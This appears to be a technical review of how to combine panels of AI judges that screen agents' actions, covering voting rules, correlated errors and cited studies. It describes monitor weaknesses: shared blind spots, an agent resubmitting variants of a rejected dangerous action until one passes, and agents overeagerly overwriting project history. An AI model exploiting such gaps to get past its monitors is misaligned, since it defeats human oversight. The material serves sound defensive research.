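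A majority vote can overrule the only judge that detected a problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports on panels of three judges in a fact-checking task where some claims had evidence both for and against them. The judges could label such evidence as conflicting. Under the majority rule, the panels wrongly picked a side on 18.7 percent of the conflicting claims. When one judge's report of a conflict was enough for the panel to apply that label, the figure fell to 10 percent.

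### How to count a request for a person

Many judges can also escalate an action, so the combination rule has to specify how to count an escalation. In one of the few direct tests of these panels, Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran four AI judges on 560 dangerous agent actions. One judge, GPT-5.5, escalated 47 of them. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if an escalation counts as a catch and 9.8 percent if it does not.

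Whether escalations count as catches also affects how useful GPT-5.5 looks on a panel. When they count, the other three judges together let 26 of the 560 actions through under the veto rule. Adding GPT-5.5 stopped 21 of those, 8 of them by escalating to a person. An escalation helps only if the person answers and reviews the action carefully, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

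### Combining scores and weights

Taking the highest score is equivalent to the veto rule, because the highest score is above the threshold exactly when at least one score is. Averaging works differently because the size of each score matters. Suppose two of three judges overlook the release branch and estimate an expected loss of 0.1 hours, while the third accounts for it and estimates 10 hours. The mean is 3.4 hours, far above the 0.25 hours lost to a block, so the panel blocks the deletion. A majority vote would have allowed it. Averaging expected losses lets one judge's discovery of a serious risk count without letting every mild concern block an action.

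Averaging lets one judge that exaggerates control the result. It also requires scores that measure actual quantities, so it does not suit ordinal risk grades.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used the mean of scores from three AI judges, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to rate ten models' answers about 300 hospital patients. Using the median instead made little difference because the judges agreed closely. The judges were also consistently stricter than panels of human experts. Averaging can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it doesn't remove a tendency that all the judges share.

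Weighted voting takes account of how reliable each judge is. If errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the best weights. The judge in the example says block for 80 percent of dangerous actions and 5 percent of acceptable ones, so its block vote multiplies the odds of danger by 80/5, or 16. Its allow vote divides the odds by 95/20, or 4.75. With 20 dangerous actions per 980 acceptable ones, the odds start at 1 to 49, and three such judges give these results:

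| Judges who say block | Probability that the action is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 99% |

The gate can compare these probabilities with a threshold that depends on each action's possible loss. A more accurate judge should get more weight. If a judge missed 5 percent of harmful actions and blocked 1 percent of safe ones, its block vote would multiply the odds that an action is harmful by 95.

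To set such weights, a developer needs each judge's error rates on similar actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that miss rates are hard to measure. Weighting also can't correct errors that the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges on a language task carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that no weighting could raise that number to three.

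### Judging in series

The rules so far assume that every judge evaluates every action. In Claude Code's two-step gate, the slower second step evaluates only the actions that the quick first step flags. The first step outputs yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model gets the same material again and reasons before giving its output. The gate blocks an action only if both steps return a block, which is the unanimity rule applied to two judgments.

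Anthropic published error rates for the screen alone and for the whole gate, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time:

| Test set | Error | Screen alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step reviews only the actions the screen blocked, so it can overturn a block but can't catch anything the screen missed. It can therefore only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate, and its quality depends on how much it does of each. It cleared about 95 percent of the screen's false alarms, but also released about 11 percent of the overeager actions and 4 percent of the synthetic leaks that the screen had caught. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the whole gate's true miss rate on such actions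 could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not cover overwriting the project's history. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to justify a dangerous action this way.

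The reasoning step is still a good tradeoff for most coding work. If 20 in 1,000 actions are dangerous and are missed at the same rate as overeager actions, the step would prevent about 79 false blocks but miss two more dangerous actions. Dangerous actions are probably rarer than that in ordinary use, in which case the step would prevent even more false blocks for each extra miss.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) arranges two steps in the opposite way. A set of 170 handwritten rules checks each action first, and a block from the rules is final. A language model judges everything else, and the system applies the more severe of the two verdicts. Either step can therefore block an action, as under the veto rule, and the errors shift in the opposite direction, with fewer misses and more false alarms. On a test of 300 actions, adding the model cut misses from 5.4 to 0.8 percent of the dangerous actions,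 or from seven actions to one. The share of acceptable actions that drew a warning, an escalation or a block rose from 2.3 to 9 percent. In a small trial, Yang consulted the model only when the rules had returned a warning or an escalation. This kept about 80 percent of the reduction in misses, with about 30 percent of the extra false alarms.

The two arrangements also differ in how much computation they need. In Claude Code, the review ends if the screen allows the action, so more than 91 percent of the real actions in the test needed no reasoning. When judges run in series and each can veto, only a block ends the review early, so nearly every acceptable action has to pass every judge.

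### Trusting the most pessimistic theory

Some researchers have looked for combination rules with a mathematical guarantee. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm and the right member is in the minority, the average may be far too low. The highest estimate can never be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

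A committee that listened to every far-fetched theory would block everything, so the method considers only plausible ones. It weighs each theory τ by its posterior probability given the data *D*, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The method ranks the theories by this weight. A theory stays on the committee if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound for any proposed action:

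P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | action, τ) among the remaining theories

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ. The observations do not have to be independent. If they are, a simpler version of the bound needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This version holds only after enough data, and the proof does not establish how much is enough.

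The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. The system must also be able to compute the posterior weights, and someone must have defined harm as an event that either happens or does not.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If 1,024 theories are equally likely at the start and δ is 5 percent, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000, so a theory with almost no support can still block an action.

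Bengio and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which an agent chose among ten arms of a gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. With a very small α, the check rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent died often. With values in between, the agent did about as well as it did with a check that averaged over all the theories.

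Taking the highest score from a panel has the same form as this bound but lacks its guarantee, because three language models are not a complete list of theories. If none of them accounts for the release branch, their highest score can be far too low.

### Agreement among models that may be malicious

Another danger is that one of the models is itself malicious. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models that produce outputs, not judges that assess them. Their method takes *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks all *k* models how likely they would have been to produce that output. It then accepts the output with this probability:

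(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities)

Suppose two of three models are safe and would each produce a certain output with probability 0.01, while the third would produce it with probability 0.9. The method accepts that output only about 3 percent of the time. After *R* failed rounds it abstains, returning nothing.

The risk of an unsafe output is then at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 4, the risk is at most four in a million, whatever the remaining models do. The bound holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

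The drawback is that the method usually abstains, returning nothing, if the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round and on none with four rounds.

Kalai and colleagues understandably leave agents to future work. Their bound covers one output at a time, so the risk can add up over a task with a thousand steps. It also treats each output as safe or unsafe by itself, while an agent can do harm through a sequence of actions, as in the earlier example of the deleted backup. The method also works less well on long outputs, because even well-behaved models rarely overlap on them.

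Overlap is easier to get when the only outputs are allow and block, so the method might suit a panel of judges better than a group of agents. It would protect the gate against a judge that an attacker controls, but would do little about ordinary mistakes. If the safe judges miss 20 percent of dangerous actions, the bound on the panel's miss rate can be no lower than 20 percent.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for abstaining too often and for being open to manipulation when the unsafe models collude. The proposed replacement never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the outputs it had rejected. That may help a chatbot, but abstention is useful in a gate because the gate can then pass the action to a person.

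### Asking the same model many times

A panel can consist of copies of one model, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a system in which *n* copies of one model check each output. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise it generates a new one and the copies vote again.

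Their simpler estimate of the failure rate needs three measured quantities: the share *b* of generated outputs that are bad, and the probabilities that one checker approves a good output (*a*₉ₒₒd) or a bad one (*a*bad). An output with approval probability *a* passes with probability

p(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

and the share of released outputs that are bad is

failure rate = b × p(a_bad) / [b × p(a_bad) + (1 − b) × p(a_good)]

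The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that every bad output has the same chance of approval. Under those assumptions, the failure rate falls exponentially as checkers are added. Watts and Sokol calculate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost only 41 to 50 times as much as using no checkers. Because checkers approve some bad outputs more often than others, Watts and Sokol also make a more careful estimate that gives each output its own approval rate. This raises the cost to between 109 and 160 times that of using no checkers.

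The system was tested with six checkers on two tasks, neither of which involved agent actions. In one, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to change a correct answer to a math problem. In the other, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer service bot.

| Task | Simple estimate | Careful estimate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math answer | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

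The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the simple estimates match the formula only with a threshold of three.

The predictions look good, but the failure rate depends on how often the bot writes unsafe replies as well as how often the panel misses them. In the password task, the system released 32 unsafe replies and rejected 136, so the panel missed 19 percent of the unsafe replies. A single checker had missed 18.4 percent in the earlier measurements. With independent votes and a threshold of three, the panel should have missed about 8 percent. The failure rate was low mainly because the bot seldom gave the password away.

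Watts and Sokol prove that adding checkers can make failures as rare as desired if the output that checkers approve most often is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. If the checkers usually approve a particular dangerous command, adding more checkers only makes its approval more certain.

Letting an agent generate a new action after a gate rejects one also carries a risk, because the agent can keep proposing variants of a dangerous action until a vote passes one. If each attempt has an independent 8 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 22 percent. The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex reduce this risk.

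### Discussion and evidence fusion

A vote records that one judge objected but not why. If the judges can read one another's reasons, the one who spotted the release branch can tell the others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel in which three copies of GPT-5.5 check whether a source supports a claim. One acts as a skeptic and looks for errors, one acts as an advocate and defends the claim, and one acts as a domain expert and checks whether anything is missing. They first answer separately, then read one another's arguments and may change their answers.

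Judges who discuss a claim still need a rule for combining their votes. In this panel the skeptic has a veto, but the program counts the majority first, so the skeptic can't overturn two colleagues who accept the claim. For the veto to be real, the program would have to apply it before the majority rule. Discussion can also make judges conform to the group, in which case their final votes carry less independent information than their first ones. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tries to reduce this conformity.

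Evidence fusion keeps the judges apart but lets them report how much they do not know. The best-known version is Dempster–Shafer theory, which *Group Perspective Matters* uses to combine evidence from several models. Each judge divides a total belief of 1 among "dangerous", "acceptable" and "don't know". Suppose one judge assigns 0.6 to dangerous and 0.4 to don't know, while another assigns 0.5 to acceptable and 0.5 to don't know. The method multiplies each pair of beliefs, discards the 0.3 that is contradictory, and rescales the rest:

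| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Acceptable | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Don't know | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.29 |

A gate could escalate an action when the combined weight on "don't know" remains large, much as Fleming and colleagues propose for uncertainty. But the method treats each report as separate evidence. If two judges each assign 0.6 to "dangerous" and 0.4 to "don't know", the combined belief in "dangerous" is 0.84, even if both based their scores on the same fact.

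*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) compared debate with voting on eight sets of chatbot replies, again not agent actions. In its debates, an attacker and a defender argue for two rounds about whether a reply breaks a written policy, and a judge then scores the threat. With one underlying model, debate averaged 87 percent accuracy and voting with evidence fusion averaged 86 percent. With a second model, both averaged 86 percent. A single judge that reasoned before answering reached 85 percent with the first model and 86 percent with the second.

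## Whether the judges err independently

Most of the low miss rates in the last section came from multiplying the judges' error rates together, which works only if their mistakes are unrelated. Three judges that each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions let 0.8 percent through under the veto rule if they err independently. If they always make the same mistakes, they let through the full 20 percent, and the second and third judges add cost without catching anything more. Most measurements of where real judges fall between those extremes come from language and knowledge tests, but one comes from agents' actions.

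### The jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 analyzed majority votes on questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as a defendant's guilt. His theorem has two premises:

1. Every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is better than 50 percent.
2. The judges err independently, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely.

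It follows that adding judges to an odd-numbered panel makes the majority more likely to be right, and that this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. For *n* judges that are each right with probability *p*:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

With judges that catch 80 percent of dangerous actions, the majority's miss rate falls quickly:

| Judges | Majority's miss rate if errors are independent |
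|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

A developer can check the first premise by testing each judge alone. The premise has to hold for dangerous actions separately from safe ones, because a judge can be accurate overall and still miss most dangerous actions. It can also fail for just one kind of dangerous action. If each judge independently catches only 40 percent of that kind, a majority vote of three judges catches 35 percent and a majority vote of nine catches 27 percent, so a larger panel is worse.

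The case for a panel depends mostly on the second premise, that the judges err independently, and keeping the judges apart is not enough to make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but a convincing liar in the witness box can still mislead them all. Anything the judges share, such as their evidence or their way of thinking about it, makes their errors correlated.

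Considering each kind of case separately may satisfy the theorem's independence premise but violate its competence premise. Among trials with a lying witness, the jurors' remaining errors might well be independent, but each juror is probably wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It limits how much a gate can improve by adding judges. If judges tend to be wrong about one dangerous action in ten because the command looks routine, a majority of a thousand judges will miss that tenth almost every time.

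### Correlation and effective votes

The usual measure of how far two judges' errors go together is their correlation, *r*. If the judges err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂:

r = [P(both err) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula round to find how often both judges fail:

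P(both err) = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two judges each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both will miss 4 percent of those actions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average in the main study below, both will miss 10.3 percent.

Correlation also limits what a panel gains from averaging scores. If *n* judges' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

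σ² [r + (1 − r)/n]

With independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well, the panel's *effective votes*:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for people sampled from the same household or town. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies it to committees that rate candidates. At a correlation of 0.391 it gives:

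| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The ceiling is 1/*r*. Going from nine judges to a hundred adds about a third of a vote.

### The three-judge panel with shared errors

Effective votes describe an average, so they do not directly give the miss rate of a veto or a majority. Calculating that rate requires a model of how the errors overlap. In a simple model, the three judges from the last section still each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions and block 5 percent of acceptable ones. On a randomly chosen 40 percent of actions, one judge's verdict counts for all three. On the other 60 percent, the judges err independently. The errors of any two judges then have a correlation of 0.4.

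Under the veto rule, the miss rate becomes

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.085

and the other rates follow in the same way:

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Veto | 0.8% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 14.2% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 37.3% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

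Shared errors increase misses most under the veto rule, to more than ten times as many, because that rule relies most on at least one judge noticing a problem. Its miss rate is still less than half the single judge's. The choice between veto and majority does not change in this model, because shared errors shrink the difference in misses and the difference in false blocks by the same 40 percent. Veto is still better than majority only if a miss is at least about 69 times as harmful as a false block.

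Adding more judges with a veto now makes little sense. The miss rate can't fall below 8 percent, because on that share of dangerous actions a shared draw makes all the judges miss together. Using nine judges would lower the miss rate from 8.5 to 8.0 percent but raise the rate of false blocks from 10.6 to 24 percent.

This is only one of many ways to arrive at a correlation of 0.4. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. With the same three judges and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, the possibilities are remarkably wide:

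| How the misses overlap | Veto misses | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges miss the same action as rarely as possible | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| 40 percent shared draws | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Whenever two judges miss an action, so does the third | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In the top row, the veto panel does as well as an independent one, and the majority-vote panel does worse than a single judge. A developer who knows only the average correlation can't tell which row applies.

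Chen also measured joint failures directly, although the models were answering questions, not judging actions. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Its predictions were accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew, as one would expect if some problems are too hard for every model. A developer using the veto rule should therefore count how often all the judges miss the same dangerous action instead of inferring it from pairwise correlations.

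The number of questions that every model gets wrong depends on whether the models are given answers to choose from. Chen found no such questions among 79 multiple-choice science questions, but without the choices, every model got the same 10 wrong. When there are options, some model in a large group will pick the right one by luck. A judge at a gate chooses only between allow and block, so it can also catch a dangerous action by luck, and it can block an acceptable one the same way.

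### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, has the most detailed measurement of a judging panel. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged items from three language datasets, not agents' actions. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations.

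Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers.

Kohli ran a simulation to find out how much independence would have helped. It drew the nine judges' votes independently, 10,000 times per item, using each judge's real rate of confusing one label with another. These rates were measured separately for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. The simulated judges were therefore as accurate as the real ones and had trouble with the same broad groups of items, but their errors were otherwise independent.

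| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Real panel, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI the panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member, a difference well within chance, and on the other three it scored lower. Choosing the best judge requires labeled examples, but so does testing the panel. Removing a judge from the MNLI panel raised its accuracy in six of nine cases, mostly by less than a point.

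The errors piled up on particular items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and it was correct on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. The simulation predicted nearly 100 percent. (On 22 of the 51 items, the judges were all wrong but chose different wrong labels. At a gate with only two verdicts, judges that are all wrong are always unanimous.)

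Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers did not help; the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent.

### How much of this applies to a gate

In the three language datasets, a judge's label counts as an "error" if it differs from the one people chose most often, and people often disagreed. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from the most disputed, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from that third. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the people. If all nine judges reject a label that most people also rejected, counting nine errors is questionable, and it raises the measured correlation.

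Disputed labels can't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench, whose correct answers do not come from a vote, had the highest correlation of the four.

Human labels are also worth fewer independent votes than their count. Ten labels per item were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the hundred that each item had received. The simulated raters therefore had nothing in common except the item, and the entire shortfall comes from some items being harder or more disputed than others. By the effective-votes formula, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, and nine such people would be worth between 3.9 and 5.5 votes. That range is a fairer standard for nine AI judges than nine votes, and the models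 reached roughly half of it.

Difficulty probably explains more of the models' correlation than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis sorted items into only three difficulty groups. With ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5 percent of the MNLI panel's shortfall instead of 6.8 percent. But a harmful action that gets past a gate does the same harm whether or not it was hard to judge, so predictions of harm should use the total correlation, including the part that difficulty explains.

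A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "color: silver". The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority was still more accurate than any single judge and matched the final labels 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates the panel's accuracy, because the panel itself had approved most of the final labels and no person had checked them. The small number of effective votes means that most of the 21 judges were redundant, and a handful might have done nearly as well.

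None of these judges were deciding whether an agent's action should run, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Yang tested this directly by having four judges assess 560 dangerous actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1 percent of the time, or about 6 actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43, close to what Kohli found on quite different tasks.

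Yang expresses this as the number of independent judges that would produce the same joint miss rate. When both judges have the same miss rate:

equivalent judges = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(miss rate of one judge)

For this pair, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is 1.3. Across all six pairs, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 1.6. This ratio suits the veto rule better than effective votes do, because it is calculated directly from the joint misses.

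The best judge also shared most of its mistakes with the others. If escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 allowed only 8 of the 560 actions, and the other three judges all allowed 5 of those 8. If the errors had been unrelated, the expected number of actions allowed by all four judges would have been below one.

Three of the four judges were Claude models, so the panel was less varied than Kohli's, but Yang found the same pattern with a judge from a third company. The test actions were written for the test, and nobody adapted them to fool the judges, whereas a determined attacker would look for actions that all the judges miss.

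However, errors can be nearly independent. A set of hand-written rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. Both missed the same 7 actions, close to the 8 expected if their errors were independent.

### Escalating when the judges disagree

A natural way to use a panel is to accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to a person. This saves the person time, and disagreement marks harder cases. The AURA-Eval judges, for instance, matched the human label far more often when they were unanimous.

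The weakness of this rule is that a dangerous action reaches the person only if at least one judge objects. It can never miss fewer dangerous actions than the veto rule. Suppose the three judges from the earlier example face 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the person makes no mistakes:

| | Independent errors | 40 percent shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the person reviews | 149 | 90 |
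| Dangerous actions among them | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| Dangerous actions that run without review | 0.2 | 1.7 |

When the judges share errors, more than ten times as many dangerous actions get through. The person also has 40 percent less to review, so a developer watching the workload might think the panel had improved.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains in general terms why the judges' own scores can't reveal the problem. Split judge *j*'s error into a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u*ⱼ that is its own:

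eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Subtracting one judge's score from another cancels the shared error *c*, so the differences between judges depend only on their individual errors, the *u* terms. Averaging the scores also reduces only the *u* terms. If all three judges overlook the release branch and estimate an expected loss of 0.1 hours, they agree perfectly but are all wrong by 9.9 hours. Detecting the shared error requires either information from outside the panel, such as a person's label or a known outcome, or a further assumption about how the judges err.

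Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements to measure how many errors disagreement reveals. Part of the study used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. When two probes judged the same false statements, disagreement revealed only 39 to 43 percent of the better probe's errors. That percentage may not apply to a panel that checks an agent's actions, because the panel compares written verdicts. But errors in the models' written answers were correlated to a similar degree as the probes' errors.

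Estimates of how often a unanimous panel is wrong vary enormously:

| Judging task | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Product claims, SynthAVE | 0 of 100 audited |
| Safety of agents' decisions, AURA-Eval | 2.6% |
| Relations between sentences, Kohli | 9.1% |
| Three medical tests, *Unanimously Wrong* | 13.4% to 22.3% |
| Expert-level medical test, *Unanimously Wrong* | 79.0% |

Scarinci and colleagues audited only answers that also matched the label from the system that generated the data, so those answers had already passed an extra check. They audited 100 cases, so the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question. On the hardest test, all eight agreed on 29 percent of the questions, and about four in five of those unanimous answers were wrong. This suggests that agreement is least reliable on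 hard questions, where people are most likely to need help.

Unanimous mistakes can be rare on tasks with firm answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Only four of the six turned out to be real errors. In one of the six, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. They had followed the same convention, and a fifth model might well have too. Authorization has no firm answer, so the math result is a poor guide to it.

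Some checks can expose some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both share an error. After correcting for the models' habit of saying yes, this test found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest because the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right when there are no labels.

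A developer could adapt this to a gate by asking each judge, in separate calls, whether the user permitted the action and whether the action exceeds what the user permitted. A judge that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, which would be grounds for escalation even if the whole panel had voted to allow the action. None of these studies tested this on agents' actions, and a judge that misread the user's request would pass the check.

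New evidence can also unsettle a wrong consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and then asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the time and correct ones 3.3 to 5.5 percent, so most wrong answers stayed the same. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 answers. Giving one judge on a panel the role of skeptic may therefore do little unless that judge also gets new evidence.

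### Voting rules that account for shared errors

If judges share errors, a panel should not count their votes as separate pieces of evidence. The three-judge example makes the size of the correction clear. In the last section, Bayes' rule turned the number of block votes into a probability that the action was dangerous, assuming independence. Repeating the calculation with 40 percent shared draws gives:

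| Judges that say block | Danger, independent errors | Danger, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 99% | 39% |

When three judges share errors, a unanimous vote to block is weaker evidence that an action is risky than a two-to-one vote. The unanimous vote may be a single false alarm counted three times, whereas judges can split only if they decided separately. No set of weights on the individual votes can produce this result, because a block vote would have to raise the score when it is the second and lower it when it is the third.

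Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method that can learn such patterns. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose neighboring atoms tend to line up. Here the judges take the place of the atoms. Each judge has its own tendency to vote 1, and each pair has a coupling that makes the two more or less likely to vote 1 together. If *J*ⱼ is 1 when judge *j* says block and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that the action is dangerous are

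b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where the last sum runs over all pairs. If the couplings are the same for dangerous and acceptable actions, every *b*ⱼₖ is zero and the rule reduces to a weighted vote. The weights differ from the ones that independence would give, so redundant judges count for less. If the couplings differ, agreement between two judges is evidence in its own right.

A poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning gives an example of how a majority vote among three judges can mislead when their votes are correlated. The second and third judges tend to agree when the true answer is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. If they both vote 1 and the first judge votes 0, the majority vote is 1, but the agreement between the second and third makes 0 more likely. In a panel that screens an agent's actions, this might happen if one judge is good at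 spotting deletions and another at spotting data leaks, but both flag unusual, harmless syntax.

The main theorem concerns judges that each vote 1 half the time, whatever the true answer, so that only the couplings between judges depend on the answer. A vote that assumes independence gets no information from such judges, however many there are, while the best possible rule uses the couplings, and its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows. An extension covers judges that are each better than chance. The best rule's error rate again approaches zero, but the error rate of a vote that assumes independence levels off above zero. The constructions are artificial, but they prove that adding judges does not always remove the damage from ignoring shared errors.

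In the experiments, six judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. None of these tasks involved agents. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
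| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The fullest model beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points. In the conference version, which lists ten judges, the gain was 6 to 10 points. These gains are large for a method that needs no extra calls to the judges and learns from their votes without correct labels.

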